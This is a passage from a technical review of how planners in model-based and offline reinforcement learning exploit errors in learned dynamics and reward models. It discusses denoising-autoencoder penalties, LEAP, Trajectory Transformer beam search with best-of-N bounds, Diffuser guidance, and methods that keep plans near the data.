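The penalty made a large difference on the chemical reactor, where the unregularised plan had switched the valves abruptly. The model was trained on about half a million time steps. The planner chose 300 settings for each of three valves, covering 30 hours, and ran 10,000 steps of Adam starting from the conventional controller's actions. With the penalty, the reactor stayed close to the prediction and reached the target in about ten hours, much sooner than under the conventional controller. The reactor's pressure limit is 3,000 kPa according to the paper's appendix. The 300 kPa in the main text is probably a misprint, since the planner was aiming for 2,850 kPa. The example shows that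 a planner can exploit its model even with few controls and plenty of training data.

Boney and colleagues tested three PETS ensembles on half-cheetah, running five episodes with each and replanning after every action. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation.

| Planner | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

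The penalty has a clear effect on Adam. The gain for CEM is less certain, because it is smaller than the spread between episodes and there were only three models. On the cart and pole, where neither planner exploited the model, the penalty made no noticeable difference.

They also tried a much simpler density, a Gaussian that treats every state and action variable as independent. With Adam on half-cheetah, it helped in the first few episodes but then kept leading the planner to the same poor solution. This may be partly because such a density cannot detect unusual combinations of individually common values.

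When the agent learned from scratch, the penalty sped up early learning but held it back later. With a single network instead of an ensemble, half-cheetah learned to run within a couple of episodes, but it stopped improving after about ten and never matched PETS. Boney and colleagues attribute the plateau to too little exploration, since the penalty discourages the unfamiliar actions that would improve the model. Adding random noise to the actions raised the final return, which supports their explanation.

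### Can the planner exploit the penalty too?

Boney and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that a denoising autoencoder is safe because it learns the gradient of the log-density directly, unlike most density models.

This reply has some merit when the planner uses only the slope. The planner then has no familiarity score to maximise, only a direction to move in, and one wrong direction matters less than one wrongly high score. But the network can still be wrong over a whole region and steer the plan to a point where $g(x)=x$ even though no data lie nearby.

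The reply doesn't fit the penalty actually used. The penalty, $\|g(x)-x\|^2$, is computed by a neural network, the autoencoder $g$, and both CEM and Adam search for plans that make it small. The autoencoder was trained only on recorded windows with modest noise, so training doesn't constrain its output far from them. If it copies an unfamiliar window unchanged, the penalty is zero.

Even a perfect denoiser can give zero penalty to a movement that never occurs in the data. Suppose a walking robot's data contain only steps with the left foot, coded as −1, and steps with the right foot, coded as +1, in equal numbers. For an input of 0, the average of the possible originals is also 0, so the penalty is zero. Following the slope of $\log p$ would push a plan near 0 towards −1 or +1, whereas minimising the squared penalty can pull it towards 0. Boney and colleagues mention the same pair of steps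 as a case where everything in between is bad.

The results are more reassuring than the argument, since the reactor plan held up over 10,000 optimisation steps, although it started from a familiar sequence. A plan also has to exploit errors in the dynamics model and the autoencoder at once, which is harder than exploiting errors in either alone. Still, both networks learn from the same trajectories, so their errors may coincide. The round-trip check also lost part of its benefit on Wall when the search ran twice as long.

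The poor novelty scores that Tian and colleagues measured don't show whether this penalty works, because they scored the predicted states and the planned actions separately. The autoencoder takes both together as input and could detect familiar actions paired with the wrong familiar states.

### Checking the predicted outcome a second way

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes a planner for LeWM that adds a different term. Pham and Bera noticed that CEM could move away from the expert's actions on PushT while lowering the predicted cost below theirs. In the case they show, the cost fell from 4.75 to 4.40 as the largest action grew to 2.3 times the expert's largest.

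Their planner, LEAP, keeps LeWM unchanged. A small decoder $D$ converts predicted features into physical quantities such as positions, and the planner compares these with the goal's values $y_g$:

$$E(a)=\|\hat z_{H+1}-z_g\|^2+\frac{10}{2d}\sum_{k=H}^{H+1}\|D(\hat z_k)-y_g\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of physical quantities. The sum covers the last two predicted states, so a plan that only passes through the goal scores worse than one that stays there. The method needs numerical values for the goal as well as an image.

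The search works as follows:

1. A network trained to imitate recorded actions proposes a sequence. On most tasks, the planner adds randomly changed copies of it.
2. L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses gradients and estimates curvature, improves each sequence for ten iterations.
3. The planner moves every action outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
4. It recomputes the cost and selects the best sequence.

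LEAP, with at most two plans per problem, solved 94.8% of 400 problems across four tasks, compared with 77.5% for CEM on the same models. Planning took 1.28 seconds per problem instead of 1.20. The largest gain was on Cube, from 62% to 100%.

Most of this gain remains without the new decoder term. In a smaller test with 50 problems per task, CEM averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the decoder term 91.0%, and the full method 96.5%. Without that term, LEAP still differs from CEM in its starting sequence, optimiser and limit on actions. The limit is unlikely to explain the result on Cube, where clipping the actions had not helped CEM. The imitation network may account for much of the gain, but Pham and Bera did not test that network alone.

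The decoder term's own contribution (193 problems solved with it, 182 without) is also somewhat uncertain. Its weight of 10 was chosen from six values in tests of this size, and weights of 1 and 3 did worse than no decoder term. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect, for the same reason that a planner overrates its chosen plan. The larger test used new starting states but did not include the version without the decoder.

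The term can correct a plan whose predicted features are close to the goal's but whose decoded position is wrong. It can't detect a wrong prediction, because the position is decoded from those same predicted features. If the model predicts that an agent passes through a wall and arrives at the goal, the decoded position will also be at the goal. Pham and Bera therefore say that neither term guarantees that a plan stays near the data. Doubling L-BFGS from ten iterations to twenty still lowered average success from 96.5% to 91.0%.

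LEAP's imitation network only supplies a starting point, which the optimiser can move away from. Boney and colleagues' autoencoder learns which actions occur with which states, but the planner uses it only to score sequences it has already proposed. At any value of $\alpha$, a large enough predicted return can outweigh a low familiarity score. A generative model of the same joint distribution could instead propose the actions, so the search would seldom include unfamiliar ones.

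## How does sampling actions from a joint sequence model change the search?

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, a joint sequence model built to learn control from fixed datasets. The model predicts actions as well as states, and its planner samples candidate actions from those predictions. The planner still searches for the highest predicted return, but it compares only action sequences that the model has generated.

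### From a recording to a row of tokens

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, work on tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. Janner and colleagues therefore turn each recording into a row of tokens. Every time step contributes the numbers that describe the state, the numbers that make up the action, the reward $r_t$ and the reward-to-go

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,r_{t'},$$

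which is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the recording. Hopper has 11 state numbers and three action numbers, so each step takes 16 tokens. *Beam Search Description*, a web page about the planner, counts 160 tokens for a ten-step hopper plan. The paper's horizon of 15 steps makes it 240.

Each number has its own 100 bins, and its token is the bin it falls into. Uniform bins all have the same width, so for a motor command between −1 and 1, each bin would be 0.02 wide. A few extreme values in the data can stretch the range and leave many of these bins empty. Quantile bins each contain the same number of recorded values, so none is empty, but they are wide where the data are sparse.

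For every token, the network outputs a probability for each of the 100 bins, which allows distributions of any shape. In the earlier example of a walking robot whose data contain only left steps (−1) and right steps (+1), the model can assign high probability to both steps and almost none to the values in between. A Gaussian, which PETS uses for the next state, can't do this because it has a single peak.

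### What the model learns

Let $\tau_{<t}$ stand for everything before step $t$. Training maximises

$$\sum_t\Big[\log P_\theta(s_t\mid\tau_{<t})+\log P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\tau_{<t})+\log P_\theta(r_t,R_t\mid s_t,a_t,\tau_{<t})\Big].$$

Each term is a sum over tokens. The network predicts every token from all the tokens before it, including the earlier numbers in the same state or action. During training, the earlier tokens always come from the recording, not from the network's own predictions.

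The state term alone would give an ordinary dynamics model, since $\tau_{<t}$ includes the previous state and action. The action term adds an action prior, a distribution over what the recorded behaviour would do next. In the car example, the speed comes before the steering angle in the sequence, so after 110 km/h the model gives a high probability only to the small angles that drivers use on the motorway, whereas after walking pace it also allows full lock. Clipping each action to its usual range can't make this distinction, but a separately trained imitation network could, so the benefit may not depend on modelling actions and states jointly.

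The prior also captures how actions follow one another. Janner and colleagues found that the action predictions of a model trained on hopper depended more on earlier actions than on earlier states. If the recorded controller moved smoothly, such a prior makes abrupt changes in action unlikely, like the valve switching that Boney and colleagues saw in the chemical reactor.

### Beam search as a planner

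Beam search is a common way to generate text from a language model. It keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each by every possible next token, and retains the most likely results. Janner and colleagues first used it unchanged, which amounts to imitation. They trained the model on expert data, executed the first action of the most likely trajectory, and searched again. This scored 104 on hopper and 109 on the two-legged walker, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. To reach a goal, they put the desired final state at the front of the sequence, so the model generates a trajectory that fits it. On new maps of a small grid world, the agent reached 94% of its goals this way.

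Neither use maximises a predicted reward. For offline reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities determine which transitions the search generates, and the predicted return determines which ones it keeps. In the released code, *trajectory transformer* (2021), the default planner works as follows:

1. Convert the current state and the last few transitions into tokens, and make 128 copies of this sequence.
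2. Duplicate every sequence, which gives 256, and sample an action for each from the model.
3. Predict the reward and the reward-to-go that follow each action. Add the discounted rewards predicted so far to the discounted reward-to-go.
4. Keep the 128 sequences with the highest total.
5. Predict the next state for each of them, taking the likeliest bin for every number.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the plans are 15 steps long. Execute the first action of the best plan, observe the new state and start again.

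The reward-to-go keeps the search from favouring actions that bring high reward only within the 15 steps. It estimates the reward that the recorded behaviour would collect from that point on. This may be much less than a good planner could collect, but the estimate only has to guide the search. Step 5 takes the most likely next state instead of sampling one, so that the search doesn't prefer an action because of a lucky transition.

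CEM changes its sampling distribution every round, so after 30 rounds it may be sampling actions that had almost no chance of appearing in the first. Beam search samples every action from the same fixed model, given the sequence so far, so it can only select among actions the model generates, even when errors in the predicted return would favour others.

Janner and colleagues report that the method can take several seconds to choose one action when the model conditions on many past steps, which is too slow for real-time control of most systems.

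### Which version of the claim holds?

Janner and colleagues describe the effect on unfamiliar actions in two ways. When discussing planning, they write that by modelling actions jointly with states and sampling both in the same way, "we can prevent the model from being queried on out-of-distribution actions". They expect planners that treat actions as free variables to exploit the model more readily. When discussing earlier work, they write that joint modelling "already provides a bias toward generating in-distribution actions" and so makes explicit pessimism unnecessary. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) repeats the wording about a bias.

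Joint modelling by itself makes unfamiliar actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the network gives every bin some probability and sampling can therefore produce any action. These small probabilities add up over a plan. A 15-step plan for hopper contains 45 action tokens. If each independently has a 1% chance of being an unfamiliar value, about 36% of plans contain at least one.

The planner excludes some actions completely, but only through an additional sampling rule. According to the paper's appendix, it samples each number in an action from the 20 most likely of the 100 bins. The search can still sample unlikely actions this way. For example, if three bins hold 97% of the probability, it can sample any of the other 17, which share at most 3%.

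By default, *trajectory transformer* uses a stricter rule, which discards the least likely bins as long as their combined probability stays below 60% and samples from the rest. This rule does prevent the planner from sampling any action number to which the model gives a low probability. But the same rule would work with any action prior, and the paper reports no results without a rule of this kind, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the planner's success comes from joint modelling and how much from discarding unlikely actions.

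### How rarely the samples are unfamiliar

A simple calculation shows how strong the bias is. Suppose the planner draws $N$ independent plans from the model and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. Take any set of plans to which the model gives a total probability of $q$. The chance that at least one of the $N$ samples falls in this set is

$$1-(1-q)^N\le Nq.$$

The chosen plan is one of the samples, so the chance that it is in the set can't be higher than the chance that at least one sample is, no matter how much the model overrates the plans there. The same expression appears in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which analyses language models that generate $n$ answers and return the one with the highest reward.

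Suppose that 40% of all possible steering commands would make the car slide at 110 km/h, and that the model gives them a combined probability of 0.00001 at that speed. A planner that samples 256 commands from the model has at most a 0.26% chance of choosing one of them. A planner that draws 256 commands uniformly from the whole range will almost certainly evaluate at least one, since the chance of missing them all is $0.6^{256}$, or about $10^{-57}$. If the model wrongly predicts a tight, clean turn for these commands, the uniform planner will probably choose one whenever it needs a tight turn.

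In the earlier example, the planner compared 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar plans and chose an unfamiliar one worth −2.0. If it instead samples 1,000 plans from a joint model that gives the unfamiliar plans a total probability of 0.00001, the samples include an unfamiliar plan at most 1% of the time. Otherwise, the planner chooses a familiar plan worth about 3.2.

The bound applies to good plans too. If the best solution lies in a set with a probability of 0.00001, 256 samples find it at most 0.26% of the time. The model's probabilities reflect how common an action is, not whether the prediction for it is correct, so the planner misses rare good solutions as well as rare false ones.

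### How far selection moves the plans from the model

We can also measure the effect by comparing the distribution of chosen plans with the distribution of single samples. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's plans that have a lower predicted return than a given plan. That plan is chosen only if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples could be the chosen one, so the plan's density among chosen plans is $Nu^{N-1}$ times its density under the model. This ratio is at most $N$, so the chance of choosing a plan from a set that has probability $q$ under the model is at most $Nq$.

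The average logarithm of the ratio over the chosen plans is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If no two plans have the same predicted return, it equals

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With ties, this value is an upper bound on the distance, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states for language models. For 256 samples, it is about 4.5 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the same as the distance between two normal distributions of equal width whose means differ by three standard deviations. Doubling the number of samples adds about 0.7 nats, so the distance grows slowly with the size of the search.

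A divergence of 4.5 nats would not guarantee much on its own, though, because a distribution that close to the model can still put 45% of its probability on a set to which the model gives only 0.001%. Choosing the best of 256 samples can't produce such a distribution, since it can't multiply the density of any plan by more than 256. This limit is therefore much more useful against model exploitation than a limit on the divergence, which only constrains the average log ratio. Replacing sampling with an optimiser that is penalised for diverging from the model would lose the stronger guarantee.

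### What the bound leaves out

Beam search selects among partial plans after every step and branches from the ones it keeps, so the plans aren't independent. The default planner samples 256 actions at each of 15 steps, or 3,840 in all. If each sample has at most a 0.00001 probability of being an unfamiliar action, whatever came before, the chance that the search samples one at all is at most 3.8%. This bound is weaker than 0.26% but still useful.

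The bound is almost uninformative for unusual sequences of ordinary actions, which caused most of the failures that Tian and colleagues found on Cube. The planner starts with 128 copies and doubles them 15 times, which would produce about 4.2 million sequences if it discarded none. The plan it returns is one of these, so its chance of being in a rare set can be as high as 4.2 million times the set's probability. The bound is therefore useful only for sets with a probability well below one in 4.2 million. The true chance may be far lower, since the planner discards half of the candidates at every step. But it discards those with the lowest predicted returns, so a sequence whose return the model overestimates is likely to survive.

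Each time the system replans, it has another chance to choose an unfamiliar plan. If the risk is 0.26% per decision, the risk of it happening at least once in 1,000 independent decisions is 92%. One bad action matters little if the system can recover from it, but it may matter a great deal for a car on a motorway.

The probability $q$ is also the model's estimate, whereas an action's unfamiliarity depends on how rare it is in the data. A network with limited data and capacity may give some actions a much higher probability than they have in the recordings. If an action occurs once in 100,000 recorded cases but the model gives it a probability of 0.001, 256 samples will include it at least once 23% of the time. Discretisation causes a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, because the released code converts each token back to the middle of its bin, and the middle of a wide quantile bin can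 be a value that never occurs in the data.

The current state may also be unfamiliar. Ordinary driving data, for example, hardly cover a car that has begun to skid on ice. The action prior still returns a distribution in such a state, but it has to extrapolate, and any action the planner samples forms an unfamiliar state-action pair. Sampling from the prior then gives no protection, and the model's predictions may be wrong for all the candidates. A controller can reach such states through small mistakes, without ever choosing an unlikely action.

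Finally, a model can be wrong about familiar actions, as DINO-WM was on Wall because of its mislabelled data. A planner that sampled only common actions would still use these wrong predictions to choose among them, and it would still be subject to the optimizer's curse.

### Accurate predictions without a search

Janner and colleagues tested how well the transformer predicts long trajectories of the humanoid, the most complex of the simulated robots. They trained it on data from a policy that had already learned the task, and compared it with a PETS ensemble. They varied the number and size of the networks in the ensemble, but no version stayed accurate for more than a few dozen steps. The ensemble's predictions put the humanoid in physically implausible positions, while the transformer's trajectories still looked like real ones after 100 steps.

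A numerical comparison used 1,000 trajectories sampled from one starting point to estimate the distribution of states at each step. Accuracy was measured by how likely the states in held-out recordings were under that distribution. The transformer's accuracy declined much more slowly with the horizon than the ensemble's.

All the trajectories in this test follow the policy that produced the training data, and no planner selects actions. The result therefore shows that errors build up slowly under familiar behaviour, but not what happens when a search selects actions whose outcomes the model overrates. The error in Lutter and colleagues' ball-and-cup model appeared during that kind of search.

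Janner and colleagues also tried a version of the transformer that could look back only one time step. It predicted the humanoid about as well as the full version, so a long memory can't explain most of the improvement over PETS. They attribute much of it to the architecture and to predicting discretised states one number at a time. A longer memory helped more when they hid each state variable with a probability of 50%, because the model could use earlier steps to fill in some of the missing values.

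Both versions predict actions as well as states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint modelling. It does suggest that the planner might also work well because the model's errors are smaller, which leaves the search less to exploit wherever the actions come from. Janner calls predictive accuracy a major bottleneck for planning, writes that transformers largely remove that bottleneck, and names the search as the remaining limit. This led him to guided diffusion, which merges the search with the generation of trajectories.

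### Scores on the locomotion benchmark

Janner and colleagues tested planning on nine D4RL datasets for the half-cheetah, hopper and walker robots. The medium datasets come from a half-trained policy. The medium-replay datasets contain the experience that such a policy collected during training, and the medium-expert datasets mix medium and expert behaviour. The table gives scores averaged over the three robots. These scores are from 2021, so they don't show how the method ranks today.

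| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer, quantile bins | 62.3 | 72.0 | 102.3 | 78.9 |
| Trajectory Transformer, uniform bins | 64.2 | 74.3 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| CQL | 58.3 | 72.6 | 101.9 | 77.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 | 74.7 |
| MBOP | 44.8 | 21.5 | 77.1 | 47.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 61.4 | 22.9 | 58.7 | 47.7 |

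CQL learns cautious estimates of long-term return without a dynamics model. MBOP was the best earlier planner for offline data. Behaviour cloning only imitates the recorded actions. The Decision Transformer, another sequence model, generates actions for a requested return instead of searching.

The Trajectory Transformer with quantile bins has the highest average, but it leads CQL by only 1.3 points. The paper's standard errors for each dataset imply an error of about 1.3 points in the Trajectory Transformer's average, so the two methods are effectively tied. The 31-point lead over MBOP is much too large to be chance, but Janner and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may have contributed.

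Nearly all of the difference between the two kinds of bins comes from one dataset. On medium-expert half-cheetah, quantile bins scored 95.0 and uniform bins 40.8, because the velocities cover such a wide range that uniform bins are too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements. On the other eight datasets, both average about 77. Changing the discretisation can therefore more than double a score, even with the same joint modelling and search.

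On the medium datasets, planning scored barely higher than imitation (62.3 against 61.4). The gains came on datasets with behaviour of varying quality, and were largest on the replay datasets. A planner that selects among recorded kinds of behaviour and seldom departs from them should produce this pattern. But CQL and the Decision Transformer show much the same pattern, and neither plans with a dynamics model, so the pattern is consistent with the claim about familiar actions without being specific evidence for it.

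Some evidence supports the claim that joint modelling makes explicit pessimism unnecessary. The planner has no ensemble, uncertainty penalty or halting rule, yet it performs about as well as CQL, which is deliberately pessimistic. MOPO, another pessimistic method, averages 42 on the same nine combinations of robot and data, according to the score file in *trajectory transformer*. But MOPO also uses a different type of dynamics model and trains a policy instead of planning, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

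### Planning with a borrowed value function

In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Most recorded trajectories never reach the goal from where they start, so the reward-to-go gives the search little guidance. Janner and colleagues replaced it with a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well from then on. A Q-function can combine parts of different trajectories. If one trajectory leads from the start to a junction and another from the junction to the goal, the Q-function can assign a high value to walking towards the junction.

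The planner used a Q-function from IQL, an offline method that uses it to train a policy. It averaged 84.0 over five datasets, compared with 63.2 for IQL itself, 44.9 for CQL and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer. An average of 84.0 corresponds to 63 successes in 75 runs, so the planner's overall lead over IQL is unlikely to be chance. The evidence is weaker for individual mazes. In one of the two large-maze datasets, the planner succeeded in nine of 15 runs (60%), compared with 47.5% for IQL.

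This is the most controlled of the planning comparisons, because the planner and IQL use the same Q-function. Janner and colleagues suggest that a search guided by a Q-function may be less sensitive to its errors than a policy trained from it. That is plausible if the search compares only a limited set of familiar actions and so has few chances to find an overrated one. But the planner also has a dynamics model and looks several steps ahead, which could improve its choices even if the Q-function had no errors.

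### What a direct test would compare

To test the claim about unfamiliar actions, one could keep the trained transformer fixed and change only the source of the candidate actions. The model can predict the next state after any action tokens, including ones it did not generate, so one planner could sample actions from the model while a second used CEM or drew them uniformly. If joint sampling prevents exploitation, the second planner should have a larger prediction gap and produce more adversarial plans. If the two did equally well, the explanation would be the accuracy of the model's predictions rather than joint sampling.

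Janner and colleagues report no such comparison and do not compare the predicted return of their plans with the return obtained. They mention that narrower beams and shorter horizons often work just as well. For most of the half-cheetah data, the released settings use a beam of 32 sequences and a horizon of five steps instead of 128 and 15. This suggests that a small search is enough when the model proposes good actions, but exploitation tends to appear when the search gets stronger. On Wall, for example, testing only small searches would have missed the problem.

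## Does steering a joint model towards high reward bring exploitation back?

Beam search with the Trajectory Transformer can only choose among sequences that the model generates, so finding an unusually good plan takes many samples. Pushing each sample towards high predicted reward during generation reduces the number needed, because good plans become more common. But errors in the predicted reward can also push a plan away from the data.

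### Planning by denoising whole trajectories

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model of whole trajectories. It represents a plan as a table in which each column holds the state and action of one time step, and it generates all the columns at once. The planner aims to sample from

$$\tilde p(\tau)\propto p_\theta(\tau)\,h(\tau),$$

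where $p_\theta$ is the learned distribution of trajectories and $h$ is larger for more desirable ones. To maximise reward, $h(\tau)$ is $e^{J(\tau)}$, with $J$ the return. A second network $J_\phi$, trained on the same trajectories, estimates the return of a plan that still contains noise.

Planning works as follows:

1. Fill the table with Gaussian noise. This is the plan $\tau^N$.
2. At each noise level $i$, use the diffusion model to compute the mean $\mu$ of a slightly less noisy plan.
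3. Shift the mean in the direction that raises the predicted return, and sample

$$\tau^{i-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+\alpha\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla J_\phi(\mu),\ \Sigma^i\big),$$

where $\Sigma^i$ is the variance of the step and $\alpha$ the guidance weight.

4. Overwrite the first state with the current state of the system.
5. When no noise is left, execute the first action, observe the new state and start again.

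For locomotion, the plans are 32 steps long and take 20 rounds of denoising. If the task is to reach a goal, the planner also overwrites the last state with the goal, and the model fills in the rest. This requires no reward gradient.

Diffuser did best in Maze2D, a set of navigation tasks that can take hundreds of steps. It averaged 119.5 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100, compared with 47.0 for IQL. MPPI scored 16.2 even though it used the true dynamics. On block stacking with a robot arm, Diffuser averaged 54.4 out of 100 and CQL 8.1. On the nine locomotion datasets, where the reward gradient steers the plans, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about the same as CQL and the Trajectory Transformer.

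Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model and let MPPI search for the actions. This did no better than random behaviour, and they conclude that Diffuser works because it combines the model with the planner, not because its predictions are more accurate. The result fits the claim that free search over actions causes exploitation, but they give no figures for it. Diffuser was also trained to generate complete trajectories rather than to predict what follows an arbitrary action, so MPPI may have failed because Diffuser makes such predictions badly.

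### How stronger guidance moves plans away from the data

A one-dimensional example shows what the guidance weight does. Let a single number $x$ stand for a plan, and suppose that the recorded plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model predicts a reward of $x$, and the planner multiplies the density by $e^{wx}$. Completing the square gives

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{wx}=e^{w^2/2}\,e^{-(x-w)^2/2},$$

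which is a normal distribution with the same width and mean $w$. With $w=0$, the planner imitates the data. With $w=5$, a typical plan lies five standard deviations out, where fewer than one in three million recorded plans do.

Suppose the predicted reward is right only up to $x=3$. For example, $x$ could be how far a running robot leans forward, which makes it faster until it starts to topple. Beyond 3, the real reward falls as fast as it rose, so it is $6-x$. Only about one recorded plan in 740 lies beyond 3, so the reward model could easily fail to learn the change.

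| How the planner selects | Average predicted reward | Average real reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with $w=1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Guidance with $w=3$ | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Guidance with $w=5$ | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Guidance with $w=8$ | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Best of 256 samples | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Best of a million samples | 4.9 | 1.1 |

Raising the guidance weight from 1 to 5 makes the predicted reward five times as high but doesn't increase the actual reward. The trajectory model can't correct this, because its density only slows the shift towards high predicted reward, and a larger weight overcomes this effect.

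Choosing the best of many unguided samples eventually has the same effect, but moving the chosen sample five standard deviations out takes about two million samples. The number of samples also limits how much selection can raise a plan's density, and guidance has no such limit. With $w=5$, guidance multiplies the density at $x=5$ by about 270,000, and by more further out. Widening the beam weakens the protection in the same way as drawing more samples.

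When selection is moderate, most candidate plans resemble the training data, and the model usually predicts their outcomes well. The planner can then gain more by exploiting errors in the learned reward or value function that ranks the plans than by exploiting errors in the model's predictions. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) describes a planner that draws several plans from an unguided diffusion model and keeps the one that a learned critic rates highest. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) describes a planner that has no separate value estimate and instead gives its diffusion model the desired return as an input. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a shift away from the data and poor sample selection among the weaknesses of existing guided planners.

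The right weight depends on the task, and there is no general rule for setting it. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for every task except hopper with medium-expert data, where they used 0.0001. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* tuned the weight for each task between 0.001 and 10. Tuning it by running plans on the real system uses information that a fixed dataset doesn't contain.

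### Why guided plans can be impossible to execute

Guidance can produce impossible plans because the learned distribution $p_\theta$ is inexact and the guided steps don't sample exactly from the product $p_\theta h$. Without these two errors, it would never do so. If $p_\theta$ gives zero probability to plans that pass through a wall, then $p_\theta h$ does too, whatever the weight.

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, analyse the error in the guided steps. To sample from $p_\theta e^{J}$, each step should follow the slope of

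$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{J(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^i\big],$$

where $\tau^0$ is the finished plan and $\tau^i$ the noisy one. A return network trained on squared error instead learns $\mathbb E[J(\tau^0)\mid\tau^i]$, whose slope can be different. Lee and Choi give a proof that, for some noisy plan, the two slopes differ by at least a constant times $\sqrt d$, with $d$ the number of values in the plan. Long plans with many variables would then suffer most. The result can't hold for every reward, though, since the two slopes are equal in the Gaussian example with a predicted reward of $x$.

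Both this paper and an earlier one, *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023), show Diffuser plans that cross the walls of a maze. Lee and Choi counted a start-goal pair as a failure if any sampled plan crossed a wall, and found failures especially in the large maze. The planner received only a start and a goal in this test, with no reward gradient. The plans therefore show that a joint model can generate impossible trajectories without reward guidance, although fixing both ends also constrains the plan.

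*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the strength of guidance. It adds a circular forbidden area to the large maze and reports 100 episodes with random starts and goals. The steering comes from a safety rule instead of a reward, but it acts on the denoising steps in much the same way. Unmodified Diffuser reached the goal without a collision in 52% of episodes. With classifier guidance, a gentle push away from the area, success stayed at 52% and the planned paths cut just as deeply into the area.

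SafeDiffuser corrects the denoising steps much more forcefully to keep the planned path outside the forbidden area. Its plans did stay just outside, but the agent still entered the area in 23% of episodes when executing them. Success fell to 36%, and collisions with walls rose from 26% to 40%.

Yang and colleagues give a condition under which this happens. Let $d$ be a plan's distance from the region of realistic trajectories, $f$ the strength with which the guidance pushes it outwards, and $C$ the strongest pull that the denoiser can exert. A small enough guided step then increases the expected squared distance whenever

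$$d\,(f-C)>\tfrac12R,$$

where $R$ bounds the effect of the random noise in the step. In the Gaussian example, the pull towards the data grows with distance, so plans settle around $w$ and go no further. A neural network has learned little about which way to pull where it has no data, so a strongly guided plan may not settle at all.

### Keeping guided plans near the data

Lee and colleagues test whether a finished plan is realistic by adding noise to it and using the diffusion model to remove the noise. The model should restore a plan like those in its training data almost exactly, but alter a path through a wall. They call the average distance between the original and restored plans the restoration gap. Boney and colleagues' penalty also measures how far a denoiser moves a plan, but Lee and colleagues' denoiser is the model that generated the plan. If that model treats a gap in the data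 as passable, it may restore an impossible path unchanged.

On plans in the large maze, the restoration gap was larger for paths that crossed walls. Computing it repeatedly is slow, so Lee and colleagues train a network $G_\psi$ to predict it and replace the guidance gradient with

$$\nabla J_\phi(\tau)-\beta\,\nabla G_\psi(\tau),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the correction. This raised the score in the large maze from 123.5 to 135.4 and the block-stacking average from 48.8 to 58.2. The locomotion average rose from 75.3 to 81.2, but their baseline scored lower than the 77.5 that Janner and colleagues had published. Most of that difference comes from medium hopper, where the baseline scored 58.5 instead of 74.3, so the true gain is probably smaller.

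The planner can also exploit this safeguard. When Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget in the large maze, guidance from $G_\psi$ began to produce adversarial plans and the score fell. They added a further penalty on abrupt changes in how much each step of the plan contributes to the predicted gap, because a wrong prediction often depends on a single step. This raised the maze score to 143.9 but added only 0.4 points on locomotion.

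Lee and Choi use recorded trajectories instead of a second network. Their method, LoMAP, adds a correction after every guided step:

1. Estimate the noise-free plan from the current noisy one.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to it.
3. Add noise to these until they are as noisy as the current plan.
4. Find the few directions that account for 99% of the variation among them, and remove the part of the plan that lies outside these directions.

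The plans crossed walls less often than those from Diffuser or restoration-gap guidance, and they were more varied than those from restoration-gap guidance. The average locomotion score rose from 77.5 to 82.8, with two fifths of the gain coming from medium hopper. The gain was larger in AntMaze, where one diffusion model chooses intermediate goals and another plans the routes between them. Many of the intermediate goals required the robot to walk through walls, and correcting them raised the average score from 55.3 to 86.7.

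LoMAP uses no learned score that the planner could maximise, which removes one way to exploit it. But it limits only the directions in which a plan can move, not how far. Combining similar recorded trajectories can also fail. If some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average runs straight through it. The method therefore depends on finding trajectories that really are similar. It also needs access to the dataset during planning.

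Yang and colleagues don't steer the denoising steps. They group the recorded states into clusters and connect two clusters if some recording moves from one to the other within a fixed number of steps. The planner removes the clusters in the forbidden area and finds the shortest route through the rest. A diffusion model then fills in the short segments between clusters on that route. The method succeeded in 98% of the maze episodes and never entered the forbidden area. It took about one second per plan, compared with 41 seconds for SafeDiffuser.

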